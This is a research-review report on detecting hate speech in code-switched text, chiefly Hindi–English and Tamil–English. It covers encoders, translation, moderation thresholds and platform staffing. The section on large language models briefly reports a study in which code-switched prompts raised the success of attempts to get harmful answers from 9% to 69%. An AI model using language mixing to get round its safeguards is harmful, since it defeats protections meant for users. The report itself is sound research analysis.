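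Adding the nine numbers to a detector raised its score slightly:

| Detector | Without switching patterns | With switching patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector | 0.336 | 0.347 |
| Neural network | 0.388 | 0.395 |

The paper's main result for hate speech is a 17.7% improvement, from 0.336 to 0.395. Most of this comes from replacing the earlier detector with a neural network, and the switching patterns account for less than 0.01 of the 0.06 gain. The reported significance test compares only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether the patterns made a real difference.

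All four scores are also very low. Bansal and colleagues describe them as macro-F1, but a program that labelled every tweet harmless would score about 0.39 on that measure with this dataset. If the scores are instead F1 for the hateful class, a program that flagged every tweet would get 0.53. Either way, small gains for detectors this weak are poor evidence that switching helps to identify hate. The patterns may be more useful for humour, where the same team found a larger gain for the earlier detector and where the switch can be part of the joke.

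### Learning the mixing instead of the hate

A detector that learns from switching may classify a message correctly for the wrong reason. Bansal and colleagues describe a tweet, entirely in Hindi, that tells a woman not to answer contemptible people like a man it names. The earlier detector missed it, and the versions with switching patterns flagged it. The researchers credit this to the absence of switching, which is slightly more common in hateful tweets. But a birthday greeting entirely in Hindi has no switching either, so the same clue would make it look more hateful.

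Tatariya and colleagues found clear signs of this kind of shortcut in models that label emotions. They trained three language models on 14,000 Hinglish tweets, then used a method called LIME to estimate how much each word in 1,000 other tweets influenced a model's answer. English words tended to push the models towards "joy" and Hindi words towards "anger". The models had learned a real pattern, since Hindi made up 63% of the words in angry tweets and 34% in joyful ones.

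The pattern also caused mistakes. Joyful tweets that the models misclassified were 44% Hindi, compared with 29% for those they classified correctly. Tatariya and colleagues found 15 cases in which a model confused joy with a negative emotion, or anger with a positive one, because of words that were positive in English or negative in Hindi. Such extreme errors were rare, but the bias against finding joy in Hindi words extended beyond them.

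These models labelled emotions, so the results don't prove that hate speech detectors take the same shortcut. The weak correlation in the Bohra tweets suggests that a detector trained on them would gain little by doing so. The risk is greater when a dataset's creators find abuse by searching for Hindi swear words and take harmless examples from a source with more English. The amount of Hindi would then help predict the label, and a detector could score well on test data from the same dataset while wrongly flagging people who write more Hindi.

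A researcher could check for this by rewriting harmless messages with more or less English while keeping their meaning. "Kal school band hai" and "Tomorrow school is closed" should get the same low score, as should any mixture of the two. If the score rises with the share of Hindi, the detector has learned to associate Hindi itself with hate.

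## How detectors handle code-switched text

A detector can score fairly well on Hindi–English messages while making little use of the Hindi, because the familiar English words may be enough if they express the hate. When the hate is in the Hindi, the detector does better if its underlying model was trained on Hindi as people type it online, mostly in Latin letters. Models with that extra training score best on mixed text, but some of them fail completely on Hindi in its usual script.

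### From a sentence to a score

Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) give the example of a tweet that begins "Tum logon ne hi karwaya tha blasts in PAKISTAN", which means roughly "You people were the ones who had the blasts in Pakistan carried out". The tweet comes from the Hindi–English collection that Bohra and colleagues published in 2018, and annotators labelled it hateful. The accusation is in Hindi, and the English words "blasts in PAKISTAN" could come from a headline.

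A detector first splits the text into word pieces, using a fixed list compiled from its model's training text. Common words usually have their own piece, so "blasts" will probably stay whole or become "blast" and "s". *Karwaya* ("had done") is much rarer in Latin letters, so a model might split it into "kar", "way" and "a". The exact split varies between models, but fragments like these carry little meaning, and "way" is also an English word. Whole words can also look English. In this tweet, *hi* adds emphasis and is unrelated to the English greeting, and another tweet in the collection spells *logon* ("people") as *logo*.

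Next, the part of the model called the encoder turns each piece into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts it over a series of layers to reflect the surrounding pieces. It ends with one vector for the whole message. The encoder has been trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, mostly by filling in hidden words. One common encoder, mBERT, was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Hindi Wikipedia uses the Devanagari script, so mBERT's training data included little Hindi in Latin letters.

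*Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) measures how unfamiliar mixed text is to mBERT. The model's perplexity on romanised Hindi–English sentences was 462, which means it was about as uncertain over a hidden piece of text as if it had 462 equally likely options. A version trained further on Hindi–English text had a perplexity of 11.

In the last step, a small classification layer turns the message's vector into a score for hate, using what it learned from labelled examples. If those examples were all in English, the layer can recognise hate in Hindi only when the encoder gives hateful Hindi and English messages similar vectors. Researchers therefore measure how closely an encoder aligns the two languages.

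### Matching mixed sentences with their translations

The usual way to improve an encoder is to train it further on mixed text. The best-known models trained this way are HingBERT and related models from L3Cube, a research group in Pune, India. In *On Importance of Code-Mixed Embeddings for Hate Speech Identification*, Jagdale, Khade and colleagues (2024) report that the training text was about 53 million Hindi–English sentences. They found that HingBERT models beat standard BERT models on two Hindi–English hate speech datasets. Raviraj Joshi, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to create HingBERT.

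Mazumder and colleagues assembled 21,139 sentences in three versions (romanised Hindi–English, English, and Hindi in Devanagari) to see what this training changes inside an encoder. They gave an encoder a sentence in one version and 11 candidates in another, consisting of its translation and ten unrelated sentences of similar length. The encoder's answer was the candidate whose vector best matched that of the original sentence. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time.

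The table gives the average of the two directions of each comparison, such as English to mixed and mixed to English. Hing-mBERT is based on mBERT, and Hing-RoBERTa is based on XLM-R, which was trained on web pages.

| Encoder | English and mixed | English and Hindi | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 49% | 54% | 33% |
| Hing-mBERT (Latin letters) | 62% | 33% | 27% |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed (both scripts) | 64% | 51% | 49% |
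| XLM-R | 51% | 57% | 39% |
| Hing-RoBERTa (Latin letters) | 69% | 21% | 20% |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed (both scripts) | 90% | 84% | 75% |

Both encoders already matched mixed sentences with English better than with Hindi before any extra training. Training on more text in Latin letters widened the gap. Hing-RoBERTa scored 18 percentage points higher than XLM-R at matching mixed text with English, but 36 points lower at matching English with Hindi and 19 points lower at matching Hindi with mixed text.

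Mazumder and colleagues conclude that adapting an encoder to mixed text improves its link with English but weakens the link between English and Hindi, though their figures show that this loss is avoidable. In the encoder's last layer, Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed, which had Devanagari in its extra training, beat XLM-R in all three columns. Averaged over all layers, its English–Hindi score was slightly lower than XLM-R's (66% against 68%), but this drop was much smaller than the Latin-only version's. Most of the loss seems to come from leaving out Devanagari.

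A good match with English also doesn't prove that an encoder has used the Hindi words. A mixed sentence shares an alphabet and often whole words with its English translation. An encoder could find the English version of the tweet above from "blasts" and "Pakistan" alone. It couldn't match the Devanagari version this way, because the script is different. Machine translation may also have affected the comparison. Two of the three source collections, which supplied about 70% of the sentences before filtering, had no Hindi version, so the team generated one with Google Translate, apparently from the English. This could make the English and Hindi sentences more similar to each other than either is to the mixed ones.

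In every model tested, the average English word in a mixed sentence also had more influence on the sentence's vector than the average Hindi word. The English vectors predicted the mixed ones better than the Hindi vectors did, though the two together predicted them best. But the measurement of word influence concerns the size of the vector, so it does not show that English words determine whether a detector classifies a message as hateful.

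### Alignment and hate detection

Mazumder and colleagues then trained detectors on the Bohra tweets and tested each one on 457 others. They also tested the detectors on English and Hindi translations of those 457 tweets, which they made with Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model. These are the macro-F1 scores after training on the original mixed tweets:

| Encoder | Mixed tweets | English translations | Hindi translations |
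|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.671 | 0.619 | 0.537 |
| Hing-mBERT | 0.698 | 0.675 | 0.389 |
| XLM-R | 0.679 | 0.686 | 0.607 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.389 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.627 |

Hing-RoBERTa was the best detector on mixed tweets, but on the same tweets in Devanagari it scored 0.389, exactly what a program would get by labelling every message harmless. A company that tested it only on mixed text would not discover this failure.

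Some of the failure is due to the script rather than the language. After training on the Hindi translations instead, Hing-RoBERTa scored 0.671 on Hindi, so it can learn from Devanagari when it has labelled examples. The experiment did not test Hindi written in Latin letters without any English, which would show how well the detector handles the Hindi that people actually type.

A model also doesn't need to match mixed text closely with Devanagari Hindi to detect hate in mixed tweets. Hing-RoBERTa matched the two only 20% of the time, compared with 75% for Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed, yet it scored 0.029 higher on the mixed tweets. The test was small, so this may not be a real advantage, but better alignment clearly brought no large gain.

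Mazumder and colleagues tried to fix the alignment with another round of training, which pulled the vectors of each sentence's three versions together. This helped mainly with Hindi. XLM-R rose from 0.607 to 0.686 on the Hindi translations and from 0.679 to 0.697 on the mixed tweets. Hing-RoBERTa rose from 0.389 to 0.661 on Hindi but fell from 0.726 to 0.687 on the mixed tweets. The extra training could therefore make Hing-RoBERTa more useful to a platform that receives both kinds of text, but less useful as a detector for romanised messages alone.

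### Training on Hindi, English and mixed examples

Labelled code-switched messages are scarce, so researchers have tried training detectors on messages in the separate languages instead. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro (2024) trained detectors on English posts, Hindi sentences, the Bohra tweets and combinations of these, and tested them all on 686 of the Bohra tweets. The best F1 from English and Hindi together was 0.60, and adding mixed tweets raised the best score to 0.63. They conclude that examples from the separate languages can largely replace mixed ones.

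These scores are F1 for the hateful class, so they aren't comparable with the macro-F1 scores above. They are also low, since flagging every tweet as hateful would score 0.53. The best detector trained only on English and the best one trained only on mixed tweets both scored 0.54.

The 0.60 and the 0.63 also come from different models. The first belongs to XLM-R and the second to MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, with four extra layers. Following the same model from row to row gives a less tidy result:

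| Training examples | XLM-R | mBERT | MuRIL with extra layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed only | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| English only | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Hindi only | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| English and Hindi | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| All three, equal classes added | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| All three, fewer hateful examples added | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Adding code-mixed tweets to the English and Hindi examples lowered the score for XLM-R but raised it from 0.47 to at least 0.60 for MuRIL with extra layers. Whether mixed examples are worth collecting therefore depends heavily on the encoder.

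Mazumder, Kumar and Patro also conclude that Hindi examples are more useful than English ones, because the best score was 0.60 with Hindi and 0.54 with English. But only the two versions of XLM-R did better with Hindi alone than with English alone, and the other eight models they tested did worse. One likely reason is script, since the Hindi examples were in Devanagari and most of the test tweets were in Latin letters. Another likely reason is that the English examples are social media posts, like the test tweets, while the study credits its Hindi examples to HateCheckHIn, a set of test sentences.

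Adding a few hundred examples helped about as much as adding a few thousand. MuRIL without extra layers scored 0.54 when trained only on mixed tweets, and 0.62 when the training data also included either 200 or 1,400 messages in each of English and Hindi. The first few hundred may have helped the detector match what annotators count as hate, though the study doesn't test this. If it were learning new Hindi insults from the added messages, more of them should have raised the score further.

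The tweet about the blasts is one example of the benefit. The models trained only on mixed tweets missed it, but most of them detected it once they were also trained on English and Hindi examples. Sarcastic messages remained hard for nearly all of them.

### Zero-shot transfer from English

English has the most labelled data, which makes it tempting to train only on English. It accounts for 26% of the language entries in Jiang and Zubiaga's list of datasets, followed by Hindi at 9%.

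In an earlier experiment, a large amount of English training data helped little by itself. Das, Banerjee and Mukherjee (2022), in *Data Bootstrapping Approaches to Improve Low Resource Abusive Language Detection*, trained detectors on three English datasets totalling almost 130,000 posts and tested them on the Bohra tweets. The best macro-F1 was 0.464, compared with 0.389 for labelling every tweet harmless. Training on about 16,000 Hindi posts in Devanagari gave 0.548, and training on about 3,200 of the Bohra tweets gave 0.693.

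After a second round of training on 32 hateful and 32 harmless Bohra tweets, the best English-trained detector overtook the best Hindi-trained one, scoring 0.581 to 0.553. Das and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the English detector how Hindi and English combine. The examples may also have corrected how often it flagged posts, since 49% of the English posts were abusive, compared with 36% of the Bohra tweets. The 64 labelled tweets improved the English detector more than most of its English data did, so zero-shot transfer is hard to justify when even one Hindi speaker is available to label messages.

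One explanation for the failures is that detectors trained in one language can transfer poorly to another. Debora Nozza showed this in 2021 for hatred towards women in English, Spanish and Italian. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah reprint her scores in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022). When trained on English, mBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.546 on Spanish tweets about women, compared with 0.839 when trained on Spanish. On Spanish tweets about immigrants, training on English worked just as well as training on Spanish (0.633 and 0.630).

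Nozza's explanation is that people often swear without expressing hate. *Puta* is a slang word for a prostitute, but Spanish speakers also use it for emphasis. A detector that has learned to associate the English equivalent with hatred of women will flag harmless Spanish messages. The encoder's alignment may make this mistake more likely, because it links *puta* with its literal English translation.

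The datasets in Nozza's comparison differed in size, so Montariol and colleagues repeated it with 2,591 tweets for each language and topic. English-trained mBERT again did badly on Spanish tweets about women (0.417, against 0.769 with Spanish training), and this time it also did badly on Spanish tweets about immigrants (0.485, against 0.809). Its earlier success on the immigrant tweets seems to have depended on the amount of data and how it was divided, so swear words can't be the whole explanation.

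Further training on unlabelled tweets reduced the gap, much as it did for Hindi–English. XLM-T is a version of XLM-R further trained on about 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. After English training, it scored 0.615 on the Spanish tweets about women, compared with 0.516 for XLM-R.

None of these tests used mixed messages, but detectors could easily make the same error on them. Hindi–English speakers swear mostly in Hindi, so a detector trained on English labels could treat every Hindi swear word as a sign of hate, or miss these words if its encoder doesn't recognise them in Latin letters.

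### Transliterating or translating first

An engineer can transliterate the message instead of improving the detector. This converts romanised Hindi into Devanagari without changing the words, so an encoder trained on Hindi Wikipedia can recognise *karwaya*. The software must first identify which words are Hindi. If it mistakes the Hindi word *hi* for the English greeting, it will leave the word in Roman script.

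Automatic transliteration can be nearly as good as manual transliteration. Mazumder and Anil cite a 2018 study of sentiment in romanised Arabic in which a classifier had an F1 of 76% after automatic transliteration and 78% after manual transliteration. They also found conflicting evidence on whether to transliterate or translate. Transliteration worked better for question answering, while translation has helped with sentiment analysis, and they know of no study that tests which method suits which task.

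Translating a post into a single language removes the mixing, but it can also remove the abuse. Jiang and Zubiaga note that some slurs have no equivalent in other languages and that an abusive idiom can become harmless when a program translates it word for word. Das and colleagues found that translation tended to make posts less abusive, and concluded that it is better to use a detector on the original language.

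Their scores support this only in part. They tested translation on Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu, but left out mixed text because they expected the translations to be too inaccurate. Translating messages into English first improved results in all four languages for detectors trained on English and given no examples in the other language. In Hindi, the best macro-F1 was 0.597 with translation and 0.533 without. The advantage disappeared once the detectors had 32 examples of each class, when the Hindi scores were 0.719 with translation and 0.751 without. These results are from 2022, and translation software has improved since.

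The 2026 experiment by Mazumder and colleagues allows a rough test on mixed text, because they trained and tested detectors on the English translations as well as on the originals:

| Encoder | Trained and tested on mixed tweets | Trained and tested on English translations |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.671 | 0.629 |
| XLM-R | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 0.726 | 0.729 |

Translation made little difference, except to mBERT, which did worse. The test probably overstates how well translation works, since Qwen's instructions were to preserve any hate and seem to have included each tweet's label. A platform wouldn't have labels for new posts. Translating every message also costs far more than running a small detector, so on this evidence it isn't worth doing for Hindi–English.

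### Large language models

There is little evidence on how well current large language models detect code-switched hate speech. A survey by Mazumder and Anil cites benchmarks from 2023, 2025 and 2026 in which large language models did poorly on code-switched text or did worse than smaller models trained for the task. In one of these, Yang and Chai (2025) found that accuracy fell on code-switched input across 18 languages. The survey gives no scores for hate speech.

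Results on related tasks are mixed. OpenAI's o3 did well on Singlish test messages, but many of those are close to standard English. Mazumder and Anil describe a 2026 study in which models answered knowledge questions less accurately in Indian languages than in English, by up to about 0.50. The gap shrank to about 0.05 when the questions mixed the same languages with English. The English words clearly helped, but a knowledge question often depends on a few key terms, and if those were in English, the models could have answered without using much of the rest.

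Code-switching can also weaken a model's safeguards. In a 2025 study by Somnath Banerjee and colleagues, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 9% of the time when prompts were in one language and 69% when they were code-switched. This is weak evidence about detection, because a model that fails to refuse a request may still be able to label it as harmful. The newest models may also behave differently.

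A newer model can be worse at aligning code-switched text than an older one. Mazumder and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small 2025 model for turning text into vectors, on their three-way matching task. They gave each model a single score for accuracy, with deductions for imbalance between directions and between language pairs. Qwen3-Embedding scored 22, well below the much older XLM-R at 40. After the extra round of training on matched sentences, it scored 80, the highest of the models they trained this way. The model could therefore learn to align mixed text with both languages, but hadn't done so in its original training.

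A fair test of today's models would need new messages. The Bohra tweets have been public since 2018, so a large language model's training data may include them, and possibly their labels.

### When English helps and when it hides a gap

English helps detectors most directly when the words that signal hate are in English. Mazumder, Kumar and Patro looked at which words their models gave most weight to, and report that after training with English and Hindi examples, the models gave more weight to English words such as "murder" and "rape". The weights are only a rough guide to why a model gives an answer, but noticing those words is very likely to help a detector.

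A detector can also learn to classify code-switched text from labelled English text, as long as its encoder has already learned the other language. Hing-RoBERTa scored 0.726 on code-switched tweets whether it was trained on the original training tweets or on their English translations. mBERT scored only 0.578 when trained on the translations. The main difference is that Hing-RoBERTa had already learned from millions of unlabelled Hindi–English sentences. The translations kept the topics and labels of the original tweets, so ordinary English datasets would probably work less well.

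A detector can score well on code-switched text even if it handles Hindi poorly, provided the English words are enough to classify most of the test messages. The Bohra tweets came from searches for politics, protests and riots, so an English word such as "blasts" may help to predict the label whatever the Hindi around it means. A researcher could check this by giving a detector only the English words of each test message, then only the Hindi words. If the detector scored almost as well on the English words alone as on the full message, it would be getting little from the Hindi. Labels for individual words would make the test more precise by letting the researcher score messages separately according to which language the hate is in. Karin Niederreiter and Dagmar Gromann worked on word-level detection of code-switched hate speech in 2025.

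Hindi–English alone can't show whether English itself is the cause. English has far more training text than Hindi, and it also appears in its normal script while the Hindi usually doesn't. Other pairs would separate these two advantages:

- **Turkish–German.** Both languages normally use Latin letters. If an encoder still relied mainly on the German, the amount of training text would be a likelier cause than romanisation.
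- **Kazakh–Russian.** Both commonly use Cyrillic, so this would be a similar test in another script, with a larger difference in the amount of text available.
- **Algerian Arabic–French.** People often write the Arabic in Latin letters, so the romanisation problem remains, but French takes the place of English. If detectors failed in the same way as on Hindi–English, English would not be the cause.

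Mazumder and Anil list a Turkish–German speech collection, and Savelyev's Kazakh–Russian messages have language labels, but neither was built for detecting hate. The Algerian comments about women that Guellil and colleagues collected have hate labels, but some contain English, so a researcher would have to select the ones that mix only Arabic and French.

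## What language mixing does to moderation decisions

When researchers rewrote about 3,000 English posts in a mixture of Tamil and English, the same moderation rules led to a different decision for about 27% of them. Most of these changes sent a post to human review, and most of the extra posts under review were harmless. Evidence from real platforms is less direct. Public detectors work poorly in many languages, and platforms employ far fewer moderators per post for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese than for English.

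### Allow, flag or review

A detector only produces a score. To turn scores into decisions, a platform can set two thresholds:

- If the score is below the low threshold, the system allows the post.
- If it is above the high threshold, the system flags the post automatically, which may mean hiding or removing it.
- If it is in between, the post goes to a human reviewer.

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review. They chose these thresholds by testing many pairs on 738 labelled English posts. Among the pairs that allowed at most 5% of the hateful posts and flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones, they picked the pair that sent the fewest posts to review. Because of the strict limit on allowing hate, a post had to score almost zero to be allowed.

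A moderation threshold is only known to work on text similar to the text used to choose it. Suppose a harmless English post scores 0.02 and passes. If adding a few Tamil words raises its score to 0.05, it goes to review, even though 0.05 still means it is very probably harmless.

Abuse in other languages can also score too low. Perspective, for example, gave an abusive Hindi word a far lower score than the same insult in English. A platform that relied on such scores could remove the English insult and leave the Hindi one up.

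### The same posts in three versions

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues started with HateBenchSet, 7,838 labelled texts that language models had written about 34 identity groups. They used software to produce a Tamil–English version and a Tamil version of each post, checked 500 random pairs by hand, and discarded about a quarter of the candidates. This left 3,017 test posts, each in English, Tamil–English and Tamil. The detector, mBERT, was trained only on English examples, and the thresholds stayed the same throughout.

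| Out of every 1,000 | English | Tamil–English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts: sent to review | 138 | 297 | 637 |
| Harmless posts: wrongly flagged | 69 | 104 | 60 |
| Hateful posts: allowed | 40 | 11 | 9 |
| Posts: decision differs from the English version | – | 265 | 557 |

The review figures in the table understate the effect on harmless posts because they combine them with hateful ones. Separate rates can be calculated from the study's figures on how decisions changed. Out of 1,000 harmless posts in English, the system allowed about 770, sent about 160 to review and flagged 69. In the mixed-language version, it allowed about 500, sent about 400 to review and flagged 104.

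About half of the test posts were hateful, but almost all posts on a real platform are harmless, so the figures for harmless posts are a better guide to how the system would perform there. However, the harmless test posts were unusual because they were about identity groups. The system allowed one of them, "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group", in English but flagged the mixed-language version. It would probably wrongly flag fewer messages about cricket or dinner.

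### Why fewer misses can come with worse detection

The system allowed fewer hateful posts when they were in mixed text, mostly because it sent them to human reviewers rather than flagging them. Of the hateful posts it had allowed in English, 79% went to review in the mixed version and 12% were flagged. Across all hateful posts, the share it flagged automatically fell from about 85% in English to about 80% in mixed text.

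The system allowed even fewer hateful posts in Tamil, but it sent 63.7% of all posts to review. A detector that couldn't read Tamil and gave every post a score of 0.5 would allow no hateful posts. Similarly, HateBERT, another detector in the study, had no training on these posts and sent every one to review, in English and in the mixture. Its rates of misses and wrongful flags were both zero, but it was useless because people would have had to make every decision.

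A lower miss rate helps users only if someone who understands the post reviews it soon. If a platform leaves posts up while they await review, a hateful post in a long queue can do as much harm as one the system missed. If the platform hides them instead, harmless posts stay hidden until a reviewer reaches them.

### Other detectors and possible remedies

The effect of mixing depends heavily on the detector. A third detector, MetaHateBERT, changed its decision on 61% of the posts when they were mixed. It wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless posts in English and 43.6% in their mixed versions, while the share sent to review fell slightly. The main harm from mixing was therefore wrongful flags, rather than the delay seen with mBERT.

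Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tested two remedies with mBERT. The first was to run the detector on both the mixed post and its English version, and to send the post to review if the two decisions differed. The second was to send a post to review unless the detector was at least 96.5% confident in its answer. The table gives the results for the mixed posts:

| Out of every 1,000 | No remedy | Compare with English | Require confidence |
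|---|---|---|---|
| Posts: sent to review | 297 | 355 | 417 |
| Harmless posts: wrongly flagged | 104 | 46 | 32 |
| Hateful posts: allowed | 11 | 3 | 16 |

Comparing with English gave the better balance, but the test favoured this method by using the original English posts. A platform would have only the mixed messages and would need to translate them first, and translation errors could change the decision. The study did not test the simpler remedy of choosing the thresholds on labelled mixed posts.

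### How far the Tamil–English result applies

The effect could be quite different in size on real messages. Software produced the mixed text, and some of it is awkward. The Pacific Islanders sentence became "Pacific Islanders oru racial group indigenous", which adds the Tamil word for "a" and scrambles the English. A Tamil speaker would be unlikely to write this, so the system may have reacted partly to bad grammar. But discarding the worst quarter of the candidates may have removed some text as messy as real messages.

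The study also covers only one language pair, and its detectors are old. mBERT dates from 2018 and, as the Hindi–English tests showed, represents mixed text poorly. A detector trained on local messages, such as LionGuard in Singapore, might change far fewer decisions. The result is good evidence that thresholds chosen on English can fail on mixed text, but it is a poor guide to how often they fail on any platform today.

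### Detectors on a day of real tweets

Random samples of real posts show how well detectors work outside research datasets. *HateDay* sampled 240,000 tweets at random from all those posted on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022, excluding retweets. The sample has 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries, and three people labelled each tweet.

For each language, the table shows the average precision of the detector that did best on the random tweets, and its score on existing research datasets.

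| Language | Research datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.401 | 0.377 |
| Spanish | 0.509 | 0.341 |
| German | 0.643 | 0.193 |
| Portuguese | 0.309 | 0.145 |
| Indonesian | 0.655 | 0.111 |
| Arabic | 0.187 | 0.102 |
| English | 0.589 | 0.101 |
| Turkish | 0.314 | 0.065 |

English has by far the most training data but scored second lowest on the random tweets. Part of the reason is that average precision tends to fall when hate is rarer, and only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% of the German ones. Another reason is that much of the hate in the English tweets was political, which research datasets seldom cover. Across the 12 samples, scores were higher where the datasets covered the same targets as the real hate (a correlation of 0.76), but had no clear link with the amount of labelled data. Twelve samples are few, but this suggests that adding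 English data of the usual kind would do little to improve scores, even for English.

Scores also varied between countries where English is the main language on Twitter, from 0.429 for India to 0.091 for Kenya. The Kenyan figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 hateful tweets.

*HateDay* doesn't score code-switched tweets separately, so it can't show how much mixing contributes to these gaps. It does show how much human review is needed. If moderators read the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most languages. Reading 10% would raise this to 70–90% in most languages, but to only 40% in Turkish. For English alone, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. At that scale, a rule that sends 30% of mixed posts to review, or 64% of Tamil ones, would flag far more than people could read.

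Perspective, which is about to close, was the best public detector in every language except German. Platforms also have private detectors and data such as user reports and account histories, so they may do better.

### What Twitter removed

The gaps between languages in hate speech detection did not lead to a measurable gap in removals, probably because Twitter removed so little hate in any language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) expanded the HateDay collection to 540,000 tweets and checked five months later which were still online. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, and some of those may have disappeared for reasons other than moderation, since hateful tweets were barely more likely to disappear than harmless ones. The test could have detected only a large difference between languages.

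They also tried GPT-5.1, which was much newer than the HateDay models. It caught a lot of the hate, but only by flagging many harmless tweets as well. Like the older detectors, it did particularly badly in non-European languages. More capable models have come out since.

The older detectors still ranked tweets well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so reviewers who started at the top would find hate much faster than by checking tweets at random. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review with the number of moderators that X (formerly Twitter) had reported for each language. In the simulation, moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across the six languages with reported numbers. They made a real difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

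The simulation combines tweets from 2022 with staffing from late 2023, after X had changed owners, so it doesn't describe either period exactly. It also assumes a slower review process than platforms probably use. With faster review, the same staff would prevent more exposure.

The company could afford more moderators, at least for some languages. Preventing 80% of exposure would cost about 1.3% of its annual revenue in English and about $21 million a year in German. Doing so in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue.

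### Moderators by language

The staffing numbers come from reports that large platforms must publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators for each language in these reports, from mid-2023 to late 2024, with the amount of content in that language. It estimates the amount of content on X from the same day of tweets, and on YouTube from about 26,000 random videos.

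For the same amount of content, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and for Spanish. YouTube averaged 55% as many as for English across these three languages. X had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. About 16 million X users in the EU lived in countries whose national language had no moderators on the platform.

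However, YouTube had more moderators per unit of content for most EU languages than for English. The figures for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic may also exaggerate their gap with English, because most content in these languages comes from outside the EU and the reports may leave out moderators who work only on other regions.

Platforms must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X and LinkedIn covered some of them, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave none. Even complete reports would omit Tamil, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili, which are not official EU languages, and would have no category for posts that mix languages.

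### What users and moderators describe

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a study by the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), covers moderation in four languages. It draws on a survey of 562 frequent social media users and interviews with moderators, company staff and others. Among Tamil speakers, 58% said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, compared with 42% for Quechua, 41% for Maghrebi Arabic (the varieties of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and 22% for Swahili.

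These percentages do not measure mistakes, because some of the posts may have broken the rules. Few Tamil speakers blamed language either. In *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) asked 83 people why a platform had acted against their posts. Only one chose "they don't understand my language", while 55 said the platform wanted to silence their opinion.

The interviews give better evidence of how language could cause errors. A policy lead at a US company said its system may translate Tamil posts into English before a moderator sees them. According to Bhatia and Elswah, reviewers sometimes don't know the original language. This can change the decision. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* reports that English speakers who read translated Mandarin posts judged their harmfulness differently from native speakers who read the originals.

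Moderators who speak the right language may not know the variety used in a post. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handle most of the Swahili from Tanzania. Some East African moderators also review English posts from the US, the UK and Canada. Moderators said they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar phrase.

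Many Tamil speakers mix in English or use Latin letters because it is convenient, but some do so to avoid moderation. Some Quechua speakers switch from Spanish to Quechua because they believe platforms rarely check it. In the paired study, however, mixing led to more flags and reviews. Mixing could have either effect, because a filter that looks for listed words will miss a new spelling, while a detector with a very low threshold may send anything unfamiliar to review. Without access to the platforms' systems, researchers can't tell which happens more often.

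Company staff gave several reasons for their approach:

- **Equal treatment.** One set of rules for the whole world is easier to apply at scale, and it means that users in different countries face the same standards.
- **Political pressure.** Uniform rules make it harder for governments to demand local exceptions.
- **Consistency.** One US company assigns posts to moderators at random, partly so that they apply the rules in the same way everywhere.
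- **Cost.** Companies said that automated tools for these languages are expensive and difficult to build because training data is scarce.

The last reason is only partly convincing. Researchers who work on these languages have built datasets and slur lists, but they told CDT that companies seldom use them. Uniform rules can also leave gaps. Tamil users said that platforms failed to act on caste-based abuse because the American rules did not mention caste.

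Platforms may soon rely on human reviewers even less. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the international advocacy network APC, describes Meta's announcement in May 2026 that it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in teams that deal with harmful content. According to reports in June, the company planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. The effect on mixed text would depend on how well the new systems interpret it. If they classified it with as little confidence as mBERT classified Tamil–English text, fewer people would be available to correct their mistakes.

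### Who bears each error

Hateful posts that a moderation system misses harm the people they attack. In the CDT interviews, Tamil speakers from oppressed castes and LGBTQ+ people described slurs that stayed up after they reported them. In the survey, 63% of the Tamil speakers who had reported a post were dissatisfied with the platform's response.

Wrongful flags and delays affect the writer instead. If a platform used the thresholds from the paired study, someone who normally mixes Tamil and English would have more posts reviewed than someone who writes the same things in English. The extra reviews would add up over hundreds of posts, much as wrongful flags do for speakers of African American English when detectors mistake their dialect for abuse. Delays would most affect news and political comment, because a post that appears two days late may no longer serve its purpose.

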